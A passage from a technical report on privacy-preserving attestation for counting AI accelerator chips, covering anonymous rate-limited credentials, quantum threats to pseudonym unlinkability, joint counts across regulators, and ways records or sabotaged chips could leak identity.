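This lower bound is safe but can be unfair to an honest operator. Suppose another company has 1,000 chips, each of which uses only 20 of its 24 tokens. The regulator receives 20,000 serial numbers, which prove only that the company has at least 834 chips.

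The count becomes exact if the chips reveal the index. Each chip has one serial number at index 0, so the number of different serial numbers at that index equals the number of chips that used that token. Tokens with different indices remain unlinkable. The epoch and the index together serve as a basename, so a day with 24 public indices, one for each hour, amounts to 24 hourly epochs.

A public index leaks information about which chip sent a report if each chip uses its tokens at its own pace. A report with index 17 must come from a chip that has already used 17 tokens that day, which may rule out many chips. One solution would be to reveal only index 0, reserve it for the count, and use the other indices for reports without revealing them. The regulator would then get an exact count and up to 23 unlinkable reports per chip, which the chips could send at any time of day.

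### Rate-limited credentials at the IETF

Work on limits of this kind has recently moved into internet standards. Privacy Pass is an IETF protocol that lets people show a website an anonymous token, for example to prove they have passed a check against abuse. Each basic token works once. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, explain that a website cannot use these tokens to limit how often one visitor returns, because nothing links that visitor's requests for tokens. Their Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let a visitor use one credential up to a fixed number of times in each "presentation context", which corresponds to a basename.

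A companion draft, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026), gives the formula. In the notation used for chips, the value that serves as a serial number is

tag = H(bsn)^(1/(f + i)).

For the chip with secret 3 and a basename that hashes to 4, the tag at index 0 is 3, because 3³ = 4, and the tag at index 1 is 18, because 18⁴ = 4. The chip proves that the tag is correct and that its index i is below the limit. An answer takes about 1,000 bytes when the limit is 24, according to the draft's formula for message sizes.

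If a tag appears twice, the website rejects the second answer. ARC has no equivalent of the value E, so a repeat links the two answers but does not reveal a key. ARC is therefore better for counting chips than the 2006 scheme, because a chip that restarts loses very little privacy and needs no glitch protection.

ARC can also produce plain pseudonyms. *IETF 123 privacy pass notes* (Trouton, 2025) records that somebody at the July 2025 IETF meeting asked whether ARC was pseudonymous, and was told that this was not the intention but a limit of one would have that effect. With that limit, the index is always 0, and each chip has one tag per basename. Several participants wanted the index hidden, and the cryptography draft of March 2026 hides it. The token format in the companion draft still includes the index in readable form, which would allow an exact count at each index but weaken privacy.

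Yun and colleagues also suggest making the credential itself expire by tying it to the time window in which it is issued. If chips used this method, each would have to enrol again in every window, and the issuer would learn which chips were still in service. For counting, this has no benefit beyond what a new basename already provides.

A more serious drawback is that checking an ARC answer requires the issuer's private key, so the issuer and the verifier must be the same organisation. A manufacturer could not enrol chips for a regulator to count. An inspected state could not check the regulator's result, and a regulator with the private key could invent credentials. Yun and colleagues chose this design to avoid pairings, which are less widely supported in software and hardware. BBS pseudonyms use pairings, but anyone can check them with a public key.

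### Expiry and quantum computers

The IETF's Privacy Pass group adopted ARC in October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it (IETF record of *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025). The group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version whose answers would stay unlinkable against quantum computers (IETF history of the protocol draft, 2026).

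*Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains the attack. A quantum computer can recover the exponent of a stored tag, which gives f + i. The number of possible indices is limited, so the attacker can try them all and find the credential's other tags. Ordinary pseudonyms are even easier to attack, because the exponent of J is f itself. A regulator that had kept its lists since 2027 could compute every chip's pseudonym for every epoch and link them. Patton thinks quantum computers capable of this could arrive as early as 2029.

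A quantum computer could also forge credentials, but this danger to the count is less urgent because the regulator can switch to a new scheme before that happens, and its earlier counts remain valid. The regulator cannot, however, restore the privacy of answers it has already stored. Patton similarly concludes that anything new for Privacy Pass should at least have unlinkability that survives quantum computers.

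One possible fix, which Patton credits to Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù, replaces the single secret with a secret polynomial of degree N. Each tag is the polynomial's value at a point that depends on the basename and the index. A polynomial of degree N has N + 1 coefficients, so N values are not enough to determine it, and even unlimited computing power cannot link up to N tags. The method still lacks a full security analysis, and it is unsuitable for high limits because the computation grows in proportion to N. Kalos and Bernstein's draft uses the same idea in its option of several secrets.

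If two regulators each count once a quarter for ten years, each chip uses only 80 pseudonyms, while hourly reports over the same period would use 87,600. The polynomial method therefore looks practical for the count itself, though the rest of each attestation would have to hide the secret equally well.

Credit tokens, another approach under discussion in the Privacy Pass group, have no long-term secret to recover. The issuer signs a random number that it cannot see, and the holder reveals the number when spending the token. To count chips, the issuer could give each chip one token per epoch, and the regulator would count the revealed numbers. Even a quantum computer could not link a number to the chip that received the token. But the issuer would have to serve every chip in every epoch, much like a Privacy CA, and would see which chips requested tokens.

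The dispenser in *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) avoids these repeated visits and produces up to k tokens that anyone can verify. The IACR (2025), an association of cryptographers, lists it as the first construction of its kind to stay unlinkable against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Because the limit of k applies to the dispenser as a whole, designers would have to tie each token to one epoch to use it for counting. Otherwise, a chip could spend two tokens in the same count.

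## Counting once across several verifiers

Giving each chip a separate pseudonym for each verifier keeps regulators from combining their records, but it also keeps them from knowing how many chips they have both counted. Suppose regulator A counts 600 chips in its country's data centres, and regulator B counts 500 that its country's companies run anywhere in the world. The total could be anywhere from 600, if A also counted all of B's chips, to 1,100, if no chip was counted twice. Two countries with an agreed joint limit of 1,000 could not tell whether they were keeping to it.

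In the group of remainders modulo 23, let regulator A's basename hash to 4, regulator B's to 9 and a joint basename to 3. Of three chips, one answers only A, one answers both regulators and one answers only B.

| Chip | Pseudonym for A | Pseudonym for B | Pseudonym under the joint basename |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 3 | 18 | none | 4 |
| f = 6 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| f = 8 | none | 13 | 6 |

A's list contains 18 and 2, and B's contains 3 and 13. The lists have no value in common, so the three chips look like four.

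### A shared basename for a joint count

The simplest remedy is for every chip to answer once more, under a basename that both regulators use. Kalos and Bernstein allow for this when they describe a "group of verifiers" that needs to recognise the same prover. The basename might read "joint count by regulators A and B, first quarter of 2027". In the small example, A now receives 4 and 16, B receives 16 and 6, and the combined list has three different values. If 200 of the real chips answer both regulators, the two lists together have 1,100 entries, 200 of them in common, so the total is 900 chips.

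The regulators can compute this total exactly without anyone else's help. Both regulators must accept credentials from the same issuers, and the chips must use the same elliptic curve for both, because pseudonyms computed on different curves can't match.

The drawback is that regulators A and B may be able to merge their records on all 200 shared chips. If a chip sends A its ordinary and joint pseudonyms together, A can file the joint pseudonym with everything it has recorded about that chip during the quarter. B can do the same, and the two can then match their records by joint pseudonym. The link ends with the epoch, provided the next joint count uses a new basename.

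The regulators could instead collect the joint pseudonyms in a separate round, so that neither knows which pseudonym belongs to which record. But this would let a dishonest operator understate the total. Suppose one operator runs all 900 chips. In the separate round, it relays A's 600 challenges to the 500 chips that B counts and to 100 others. A receives 600 joint pseudonyms, as expected, but 500 of them are also on B's list, so the total comes out at 600. To prevent this, each chip would have to prove that its joint pseudonym and its ordinary one contain the same secret, which links the two again if A can read both.

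### A monitor that holds the chip secrets

Under the monitoring arrangement in Kalos and Bernstein's draft, the chips would not need to answer a third time. Each chip gives its secret f to a monitor, as the chemical buyer does in their example, and A and B send the monitor their basenames and lists of pseudonyms. The monitor computes H(bsn)ᶠ for every secret with each basename, finds the 200 chips that appear on both lists, and reports a total of 900.

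The monitor can check whether the operator has left out any secrets. If 20 of A's pseudonyms match none of the secrets, 20 chips have withheld theirs or sent false ones. The monitor can also work out totals for past quarters, or for a third regulator, without asking the chips again.

A and B learn only the total, but the monitor can recognise the chips under any basename and in any epoch. The regulators also have to trust the total unless the monitor shows them the matches. The monitor can't answer in a chip's place with the secret alone, because a valid proof also requires the issuer's signature.

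Exporting the secrets could also expose them to the operator's host computer, which handles the chip's messages and may already store its credential. If the host could read f, the operator could sell the chip and keep responding to the monitor as if the chip were still there. The chip would therefore have to encrypt f with the monitor's public key before f left the hardware.

### A converter that matches pseudonyms on request

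A converter is a party that can translate pseudonyms from one scope to another without holding the chips' secrets. The idea comes from databases about people, where a state might store a person's health and tax records under different pseudonyms but occasionally need to match them. An early system, described in Galindo and Verheul's *Pseudonymized Data Sharing*, relied on a trusted third party to do the conversion.

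Camenisch and Lehmann (2017), in *Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms*, reduced this trust. They point out that a converter in earlier systems could return false results and exploit what it learned from the requests. Their paper revises a system they presented in 2015 for government databases. But in that system the converter creates all the pseudonyms, and the people (or chips) behind them have no way to sign what they send. That may suit a social security office, but a regulator counting chips needs each pseudonym to come with a proof from a certified chip.

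Garms and Lehmann, in *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability*, supply such a proof. Each signature carries a fresh pseudonym, so that at first even two answers from one chip to one regulator are unlinkable. The pseudonym is an encryption of hᶠ, where h is a fixed group element and only the converter has the decryption key. A joint count would work like this:

1. A and B check the chips' signatures and pool the pseudonyms.
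2. They encrypt every pseudonym a second time, with a key of their own, and send the batch to the converter.
3. The converter removes the inner encryption without seeing what is inside, and raises every value to the same random power r, which it uses for this batch only.
4. It re-encrypts the values, shuffles them and sends them back.
5. The regulators remove their own encryption and count the different values of hᶠʳ.

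In the small group, let h be 3 and the converter's private key 4. The chip with secret 6 sends A the pair (8, 9) and sends B the pair (9, 4), which look unrelated. Both decrypt to 3⁶ = 16. If r is 3, both become 16³ = 2, while the other two chips become 18 and 9, so the regulators see three different values. If they ask again next month and r is 2, the same three chips become 3, 16 and 13. The regulators therefore can't link results from different batches.

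Each pseudonym normally comes with its message, so that a researcher can see which measurements came from the same person. To count chips, the regulators could replace every message with the same blank text. They would then learn how many answers each chip gave, but not which ones.

As long as the issuer is honest, the scheme prevents an operator with 600 chips from producing more than 600 answers that remain distinct after conversion. But Garms and Lehmann assume that the converter and the party requesting a conversion both follow the protocol, and they leave out proofs that either has done so. A dishonest converter could raise two answers from one chip to different powers and count the chip twice. Between states that distrust each other, the converter would have to prove that it converted the answers correctly. *Selectively Linkable Group Signatures* (Fraser, Garms and Lehmann, 2021), a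 later paper, pursues stronger security and verifiability for this kind of scheme.

Basenames require the regulators to decide on a joint count before the chips answer, whereas a converter lets them decide afterwards. This is convenient, but pseudonyms then expire only if the converter refrains from linking old answers. If A and B kept their answers from 2027, the converter could link them in 2035. It could also link all answers for a single regulator that colluded with it, but it could not trace them back to enrolment. Using a new converter key for each epoch and destroying the old one would restore the time limit.

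Conversion takes seven exponentiations per pseudonym, or 7,700 for the 1,100 answers. Garms and Lehmann give operation counts but no timings. In an older type of scheme, an authority compares two signatures at a time, so the same job would take up to 604,450 requests.

### Computing only the size of the union

The regulators want the size of the union of two lists, which is the number of distinct items that appear on at least one of them. Cryptographic protocols can compute this number while keeping the lists private. De Cristofaro, Gasti and Tsudik (2012) proposed some of the earlier ones in *Fast and private computation of cardinality of set intersection and union*. The related protocols for private set union are less suitable because they also output the items. *Fuzzy Private Set Union via Oblivious Key Homomorphic Encryption Retrieval* (2026) explains that the receiver in such a protocol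 learns every item that only the other side had.

No protocol of this kind can correct a count that starts from ordinary pseudonyms, because it matches equal items and a chip's pseudonyms for A and B are different. Given the pseudonyms 18 and 2 from A and 3 and 13 from B, the protocol would correctly report that the union has four elements. With the real lists it would report 1,100, however many chips had answered both regulators. Each chip has to give A and B the same value, such as its pseudonym under a joint basename.

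Fenske, Mani and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed Measurement with Private Set-Union Cardinality*, built a protocol to count the users of Tor, the anonymity network. Many of Tor's relays see the same user, so their separate counts can't be added. In a count of chips, the regulators would take the relays' place:

1. Each regulator keeps a table of, say, 62,500 bins. Every bin starts at zero, but the regulator holds only one share of that zero. Several "computation parties" hold the other shares, and all of the shares add up to the bin's value.
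2. The regulator hashes each joint pseudonym to choose a bin, and adds a random number to its own share of that bin. The bin's value is now random, and almost certainly not zero.
3. At the end, the regulator splits its shares among the computation parties, which add the tables together bin by bin. A chip that both regulators have counted falls into the same bin in both tables, so it fills only one bin of the sum.
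4. The computation parties encrypt the bins with a joint key and shuffle them. They then raise each one to a random power, which hides the value of a filled bin but leaves an empty one recognisable.
5. They decrypt the bins together and count the filled ones.

The lists stay private as long as one computation party is honest. The accuracy of the total is less well protected, because a regulator can fill bins for chips that don't exist and a dishonest computation party can add items. Either can also make the run fail. *Accountable Private Set Cardinality for Distributed Measurement* (2022) extends the protocol so that the others can identify whoever caused a failure. The extended protocol can also compute the size of an intersection.

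Even when every party is honest, the count is slightly inexact, because two chips can land in the same bin. With 900 chips and 62,500 bins, the count would fall short by about six on average. Fenske and colleagues' protocol can also add random noise to hide any one item's effect on the result. At the privacy level they recommend for Tor, the noise has a standard deviation of 71. That is small relative to tens of thousands of users, but it is about 8% of 900 chips.

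In tests, a run with 62,500 bins took about an hour and six minutes, nearly all of it spent on communication. With 200,000 bins, each party that contributed a list sent about 60 megabytes, and each of the five computation parties handled about 2 gigabytes. These running times and data volumes are practical for a quarterly count.

Newer protocols are much faster. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for three or more parties that avoids bins shared by several items. It counts everything on the first party's list, then the items on the second list that are not on the first, then those on the third that are on neither, and so on. For each item, the parties hold random-looking shares that add up to zero if the item should be counted and to a random number if it shouldn't. They shuffle these sums before one party,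 the leader, opens them and counts the zeros.

Five parties with 1,048,576 items each needed 13.2 seconds to compute the union, after preparation that doesn't depend on the lists. Dong and colleagues report that counting the items in the union takes nearly the same time. An earlier approach based on general-purpose secure computation took 24.8 seconds for three parties with only 2,048 items each. The new protocol protects the lists no matter how many parties collude, but only if they all follow its instructions. The other parties also have to trust the result the leader announces, or repeat the run with a different leader.

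Two regulators could use a simpler protocol that computes the size of the overlap, since the total is 600 + 500 minus the overlap. With three regulators, the overlaps between pairs aren't enough to determine the total. If A, B and C each count 500 chips and every pair has 200 in common, the total could be anything from 900 to 1,100, depending on how many chips answered all three.

### What an exact total gives away

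An exact total always reveals the size of the overlap, because A and B know their own counts. A dishonest regulator can learn more by choosing its input. If A enters a single joint pseudonym, the total is 500 if B has counted that chip and 501 if it hasn't. After 600 runs, A knows which of its chips are on B's list.

B could insist that A enter at least 500 items, but A could make up the other 499. Adding noise would obscure the answer but make the total inexact. The regulators could also agree on one run per quarter. A would then learn about at most one chip per quarter, and would spoil that quarter's joint count by doing so.

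A and B could also bypass the protocol more simply, by swapping lists at any time. Fenske and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both assume that each party knows the items on its own list, so A and B would hold the joint pseudonyms in readable form. A thief could also steal the lists. The secure computation prevents such leaks only if neither regulator ever sees the joint pseudonyms.

The methods above suggest a way to hide the joint pseudonyms. A chip that answers regulator A would send its ordinary pseudonym in readable form and its joint pseudonym encrypted, with one proof that both contain its certified secret. Decryption would require both regulators' private keys. To count, the regulators would pool the encrypted pseudonyms. Each regulator would shuffle the pool, raise every value to a single secret power it had chosen, and prove that it had done both correctly. They would then jointly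 decrypt the results and count the distinct values.

Both regulators would see that 200 values occur twice, but neither could tell which chips they belong to. The operator from the earlier example could no longer substitute one chip for another, because the proof ties the hidden pseudonym to the visible one. A regulator also could not pad its list with invented chips if the other regulator checked the proofs. Nobody appears to have published this combination for counting chips, and although its parts are well understood, it would need its own security proof.

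### Sketches

A cardinality sketch is a short summary of a list, used to estimate how many different items are in it. One type hashes every item to a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the smallest 100. If there are 900 chips, the hundredth smallest number will be close to 0.11, and 99 divided by 0.11 gives 900. To combine two sketches, the regulators pool the numbers, remove duplicates and again keep the smallest 100. Sketches also need a joint pseudonym as input, for the same reason as the protocols above.

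With 100 numbers, the typical error is about 10%, or 90 chips. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 10,000 numbers, far more than there are chips, so the regulators might as well exchange whole lists.

Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin showed that a sketch does not protect privacy just by leaving out most of the list, and argued that it cannot be both accurate and private. In the example, A's sketch covers 600 chips, so its largest number is about 1/6. B can hash its own joint pseudonyms and check whether each result below 1/6 is in A's sketch, which shows whether A has counted that chip. B can learn this for about one in six of its chips.

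*Nearly All Cardinality Estimators Are Differentially Private* disputes the general conclusion. Differential privacy means the output would look almost the same with any one item left out. But an ordinary sketch has no randomness apart from its hash function, so the guarantee can hold only against someone who doesn't know that function. To combine their sketches, A and B must use the same hash function, so each can test for individual chips.

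Adding noise, or computing on the sketches inside a secure protocol, avoids this problem. *Split Count and Share* (2023) describes a differentially private protocol that lets two parties estimate how many entries their lists share, exchanging the same amount of data however long the lists are. This protocol might suit a rough comparison of very large fleets, but a rule about 1,000 chips needs an exact method.

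### The remedies compared

For most joint counts, a shared basename is the best choice if the regulators are allowed to see each other's records for one quarter. Otherwise, the encrypted joint pseudonym looks the most promising, but it still needs a security proof before use. The union-counting times below exclude the time the chips take to answer.

| Remedy | Total | Linkage created | Trust required | Cost |
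|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared basename | Exact | Joins both regulators' records for the epoch | No additional party | One more answer per chip, at 84 ms per check in the Scrappy tests |
| Monitor with chip secrets | Exact | Monitor can link a chip's pseudonyms in every epoch | Monitor, for privacy and for the total | One exponentiation per chip and basename; no published timing |
| Converter (Garms and Lehmann) | Exact | Answers within one batch | Converter, for privacy and for the total | Seven exponentiations per answer; no published timing |
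| Union count (Fenske and colleagues) | Slightly low, with optional noise | None beyond the size of the overlap | One honest computation party for privacy, all parties for the total | 1 h 6 min for 62,500 bins |
| Union count (Dong and colleagues) | Exact | None beyond the size of the overlap | All parties follow the protocol | About 13 s for five lists of 1,048,576 items, after preparation |
| Encrypted joint pseudonym | Exact | None beyond the size of the overlap | At least one regulator keeps its key private | Not yet built or measured |
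| Sketch of 100 numbers | Within about 10% | Reveals whether some individual chips are on a list | Regulators do not test for individual chips | Under 1 kilobyte per regulator |

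## How much tracking the links permit

The regulator can link everything a chip sends under one basename but can't match pseudonyms from different basenames. How much tracking this allows depends on what else each answer contains. Kalos and Bernstein assume that nothing linkable appears in the information a prover discloses or in other layers of the communication. A chip in a data centre may use a fixed network address, answer on a schedule, and describe its model and firmware, so the operator has to make sure the assumption holds.

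### What a record shows within an epoch

If a chip answers once a quarter, the regulator's records hold one line for it that quarter, with a pseudonym, a time and a few claims about hardware and firmware. Hourly reports produce 2,160 lines a quarter under one pseudonym, which can show patterns.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One pseudonym is silent for three weeks | A repair | Operator |
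| Eight pseudonyms fall silent in the same minute | A server failure, and which chips share the server | Operator |
| One pseudonym still reports old firmware a month after an update | A chip that known attacks might work on | Operator and its customers |
| 512 pseudonyms are busy for 30 days, then idle | One large training run | Whoever ran it |

The last pattern appears only if the regulator also collects workload reports, because an ordinary attestation doesn't measure how hard a chip is working. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 512 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, which is above the strict threshold in the treaty proposal mentioned earlier. With hourly basenames, the regulator would still see 512 busy chips every hour but couldn't tell whether they were the same ones. One long training run would look like hundreds of short jobs moving around the fleet. Telling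 these apart may be useful for policing training runs but isn't necessary for counting chips.

A move shows up only if the chip signs the name of its site or its answers start to come from another network address.

Tracking a chip matters because of what it reveals about people and companies, since the chip itself has no privacy. DAA was designed for a TPM in a personal computer, where a record of the device is also a record of a person. In a data centre, the record mostly exposes the operator's business, such as its reliability, maintenance and spare capacity. Customers are exposed if they rent whole chips for long periods and somebody can work out which ones. For example, a company might announce that it began training on 512 chips on 3 May. If exactly 512 pseudonyms became busy that day, the regulator could follow the company's work for the rest of the epoch. A customer who rents a small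 share of a chip for an hour is much harder to identify.

### Rejoining records when the epoch changes

When a new quarter begins, the regulator receives 600 new pseudonyms. It knows which operator sent them, so each chip is anonymous only among that operator's 600 chips. An operator with a single chip gets no protection, because the regulator can link that chip's pseudonyms by elimination.

In a larger fleet, the regulator can look for habits that survive the change. Suppose an operator has four chips that report hourly, and the regulator holds these records:

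| Quarter | Pseudonym | Model | Minute of report | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | Common | 12 | 9 February, 14:00–17:00 |
| First | 2 | Common | 12 | None |
| First | 9 | Common | 40 | None |
| First | 12 | Rare | 12 | 9 February, 14:00–17:00 |
| Second | 16 | Common | 12 | 20 May, 02:00–05:00 |
| Second | 3 | Common | 12 | None |
| Second | 13 | Common | 40 | None |
| Second | 8 | Rare | 12 | 20 May, 02:00–05:00 |

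Each quarter has only one chip of the rare model, so 12 and 8 are probably the same chip. Only one chip of the common model reports at 40 minutes past the hour, so 9 matches 13. That leaves 18 and 2 to pair with 16 and 3. In the first quarter, 18 failed at the same time as the rare chip, probably because they share a server. In the second quarter, 16 failed at the same time as the rare chip, so 18 matches 16, and 2 matches 3.

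All four guesses are right. The pseudonyms come from the small group used earlier, with basenames that hash to 4 and 9, and the chips' secrets are 3, 6, 8 and 5. The regulator didn't need to compute any of this. Its guesses could have been wrong if the operator had swapped chips between servers, but a long record would usually contain more clues.

Reporting times alone can let the regulator link most records from one quarter to the next. If each of 600 chips reports at its own randomly chosen second of every hour, about 508 of them have that second to themselves. If the operator keeps the same schedule in the next quarter, the regulator can rejoin about 85% of the records. The regulator can also use the grouping of chips into servers. If the 600 chips sit in 75 servers of eight, recognising one chip reduces the candidates for each of its neighbours to seven.

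The operator can remove many of these clues by sending all answers through one gateway, which shuffles them and forwards them together. The gateway also has to hand out the regulator's nonces at random, because a regulator that always sent a particular nonce to a particular machine would recognise the machine when the nonce came back. The chips could report only that their firmware is on the approved list, without giving the version, and leave out the model unless the rule depends on it. But if the chips report hourly under a quarterly basename, the gateway can't hide outages. To hide them, the operator needs shorter epochs or the unlinkable reports described earlier.

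### Narrowing down pseudonyms across verifiers

Organisations can also link pseudonyms by combining their records, without breaking any cryptography. If an issuer has granted only one credential with a particular set of attributes, everyone who sees those attributes is dealing with the same holder. *Linking Anonymous Transactions* (Pashalidis and Meyer, 2006) starts from this case, extends it to any number of users and credentials, and calls the result the "consistent view" attack.

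The organisations first compile a chronological history file. Each entry contains a pseudonym, a type of credential, and whether the holder received or showed it. Since users can't forge or share credentials, anyone who shows one must have received it earlier, perhaps under another pseudonym. The organisations then look for ways to divide the pseudonyms among users without contradicting any entry.

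Suppose agency A inspects chips and grants them credentials, which the chips later show to agency B:

1. A grants a "firmware audit" credential to the chips it knows as 18 and 2.
2. A grants an "export" credential to the chips it knows as 2 and 9.
3. A chip that B knows as 3 shows B both credentials.

The first credential shows that the chip behind 3 must be 18 or 2, and the second shows that it must be 2 or 9. In many credential systems, one user can have several pseudonyms with the same organisation, so 18, 9 and 3 could all belong to one user. This is impossible in a count of chips, because each chip has only one pseudonym per basename. That rule makes the count accurate, but it also makes this attack easier by letting the agencies conclude that A's 2 and B's 3 belong to the same chip.

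The search can be very hard. One division, in which all the pseudonyms belong to a single user, always fits the history. Pashalidis and Meyer proved that deciding whether any other division fits is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The proof turns a logic circuit into a history file. Each wire becomes a pseudonym, and two extra pseudonyms stand for "true" and "false". An organisation grants a credential to "true" and "false". A wire's pseudonym then shows that credential, so it must belong to the same user as "true" or "false". Ten more entries reproduce each logic gate. Dividing the pseudonyms between two users then amounts to finding inputs that make the circuit's output true, which is a famously hard problem. A circuit with 20 inputs and 100 internal wires becomes a history of 1,372 entries.

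Real histories are unlikely to look like this. Pashalidis and Meyer expect typical cases to be much easier, and note that the organisations could use existing software for solving logic problems. They also doubt that users could reliably make the attack hard through their behaviour, since a general strategy for doing so could help prove that P and NP are different, a major open problem in computer science. They left realistic user behaviour to later work.

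For chips, the search could be easier still. If A only grants credentials and B only checks them, the agencies have to pair entries from two lists, which computers can do quickly even with thousands of entries.

A plain count reveals almost nothing that the attack can use, because every chip shows the same type of credential from the same issuer. The risk grows with each additional certificate that chips carry from one agency to another. The attack also works on credentials that holders can show only once, or from which they disclose only some attributes. If the agencies learn which chip one pseudonym belongs to, they learn it for every pseudonym they have linked to that one.

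### Marks that an issuer could hide

An operator can see its chips' reporting times and certificates, but it might not notice a mark that the issuer has hidden in a credential. Rudolph pointed out in 2007 that DAA allows issuers to hide such marks, and *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Leung, Chen and Mitchell, 2007) examined how serious the problem was.

A DAA issuer has a long-term key and a shorter-term one. The TPM derives its secret from an internal seed and the long-term key, while the issuer signs credentials with the shorter-term key, so the issuer can replace the shorter-term key without forcing every TPM to change its secret. But a dishonest issuer could use a different shorter-term key for each device and record which device got which key. A verifier has to know which shorter-term key to use when it checks an attestation. If the verifier told the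 issuer which key it used, the issuer could look up the device.

Leung and colleagues argued that an issuer couldn't easily do this to everyone. With 100,000 devices, it would need 100,000 keys, and a single honest verifier that logged them would soon become suspicious. Colluding verifiers might also have to try all 100,000 keys on an attestation that didn't come with its key, which could take more than two hours at the speed of the Scrappy tests. Rudolph had assumed that the device sends the key, which avoids the search.

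Marking a few devices is much easier to conceal, because the issuer needs only one extra key. But an honest verifier that can link attestations under its own name might notice that very few devices use that key. In a count, the regulator would see 599 pseudonyms under one key and a single pseudonym under another. This check doesn't help if the regulator is working with the issuer.

Leung and colleagues considered several remedies:

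- An outside authority could certify every key the issuer uses, but everyone would have to trust that authority not to certify too many.
- An auditor could count how many devices use each key. If devices identified themselves to the auditor with their device keys, it would learn which devices had enrolled. If they used DAA instead, a dishonest issuer could inflate the numbers with invented devices.
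- Users could compare the keys in their credentials.

The last remedy suits data centres because an operator with 600 chips can make the comparison by itself. If all 600 credentials use the same key, nobody can use it to tell the chips apart. The key could still reveal which operator owns the chips, but the regulator already knows that.

The operator should compare everything else that its chips must disclose when they use a credential. In the BBS draft, for example, the verifier needs a "header" to check each proof, so an issuer could mark a chip by giving it a header with a unique expiry date. Leung and colleagues concluded that DAA itself can't stop an issuer from using a different key for each device, and that nobody had found a perfect solution.

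### Chips that leak their own identity

A chip's manufacturer could also build a leak into the hardware. The repaired TPM interface described earlier prevents the simplest method by having the TPM and the host jointly generate a random number. But a sabotaged TPM can still influence the result, because it has access to a hash that will become part of the signature and could abort unless that hash begins with a 0. The hash would then begin with a 0 in all of the sabotaged TPM's signatures, but in only half of an honest TPM's.

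In 2017, cryptographers published a DAA scheme that removes this influence. The TPM and the host each hold a share of the secret, which is the product of the two shares. In the small group, if the TPM's share is 2 and the host's is 7, the product is 14, which counts as 3. To compute the pseudonym for a basename that hashes to 4, the TPM sends the host 4² = 16. The host checks this value and raises it to the seventh power, which gives 18, the same pseudonym that a chip holding the whole secret 3 would produce alone.

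Only one value passes the host's check, so the TPM can't hide a message in it. The TPM also can't recognise the finished pseudonym, because it doesn't know the host's share. The host alone then proves that the issuer has certified the combined key, so the TPM can't influence the proof either. The count stays accurate, since a combined key still has only one pseudonym per basename. The designers estimated that signing and verification would each take less than 40 milliseconds. But the scheme would need larger changes to the TPM standard than the repaired interface would.

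The protection depends on an honest host and doesn't cover the contents of the message. An attestation includes measurements from the chip, and a sabotaged GPU could hide its serial number in one of them. The designers leave this problem to the surrounding system and suggest that the host clean up the message before the chip signs it. The operator's host could check every measurement against its expected value and block any attestation with a mismatch.

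A sabotaged chip could still send signals through its behaviour, for example by answering a few milliseconds late or failing to answer on certain days. A gateway that holds all answers until a fixed time would hide the delays, but it couldn't replace the missing answers.

### Quantum computers and stored pseudonyms

Honest chips, hosts and issuers don't protect stored pseudonyms from the quantum attack described earlier.

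The rest of a BBS proof would not help the attacker. A World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group adapting BBS for web credentials discussed this at a meeting recorded in W3C's *[MINUTES] Data Integrity 2025-04-25* (2025). Every BBS proof uses fresh random numbers, so even a quantum computer can't tell whether two proofs came from the same holder. A pseudonym can't use fresh random numbers, because it has to repeat within its scope.

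As a defence, the BBS draft offers the option of using N secrets, which are the coefficients of the polynomial in the pseudonym's exponent. Anyone can compute the polynomial's variable, z, from the basename.

With N = 1, the exponent is always f₀. Given the pseudonyms 18 and 16 from the earlier example, a quantum computer finds the exponent 3 for both, which links them.

With N = 2, the exponent is f₀ + f₁·z. Suppose a chip has f₀ = 3 and f₁ = 2, and the basenames for three quarters give z = 1, 2 and 5:

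| Quarter | Basename hashes to | z | Exponent | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4⁵ = 12 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 9⁷ = 4 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 3 + 10 = 13, which counts as 2 | 3² = 9 |

A quantum computer can recover the exponents 5 and 7 from the first two pseudonyms. Both fit the line 3 + 2z. But if another chip had the exponent 9 in the second quarter, 5 and 9 would also fit a line, 1 + 4z. Some line passes through any two points, and the chips chose their coefficients at random, so the attacker can't tell whether 7 or 9 came from the same chip as 5.

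The third quarter's list lets the attacker pick out the chip. The line 3 + 2z predicts the exponent 2 at z = 5 (13 modulo 11), and the attacker finds it on the list. The other line predicts 21, which is 10 modulo 11. In this tiny group, a wrong pair would match any given entry on the third list about one time in eleven, but in a full-sized group this would almost never happen.

The same reasoning works for larger N. Exactly one polynomial with N coefficients passes through any N points with different values of z, so N pseudonyms reveal nothing about whether they come from the same chip, but N + 1 can. The draft states this limit in two conflicting ways, first that pseudonyms stay unlinkable if N is greater than the number of basenames, and then that a chip can safely use up to N basenames. With N = 2, the first allows one basename and the second allows two. The example supports the second,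 but Kalos and Bernstein have yet to supply their proof. Until they do, a cautious designer could add one extra coefficient.

To link more than N pseudonyms, an attacker also has to find the right ones to test. With lists of 600 pseudonyms, there are only 360,000 pairs to try from the first two quarters if N = 2, but more than 10¹⁶⁶ combinations if N = 60. Faster methods might exist, and clues from the chips' behaviour would rule out many combinations, so operators shouldn't rely on the search being hard.

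### Every epoch uses up a basename

The limit of N applies to the total number of basenames a chip ever uses with the same coefficients. W3C's *[MINUTES] Data Integrity 2025-04-04* (2025) records an earlier discussion of a website that asks visitors for a new pseudonym every day. If N is 100, the site uses 30 of a visitor's 100 pseudonyms in a month. Three more sites that do the same would push the total past the limit, and if all four pooled their records, a quantum computer could link that visitor's pseudonyms across the sites.

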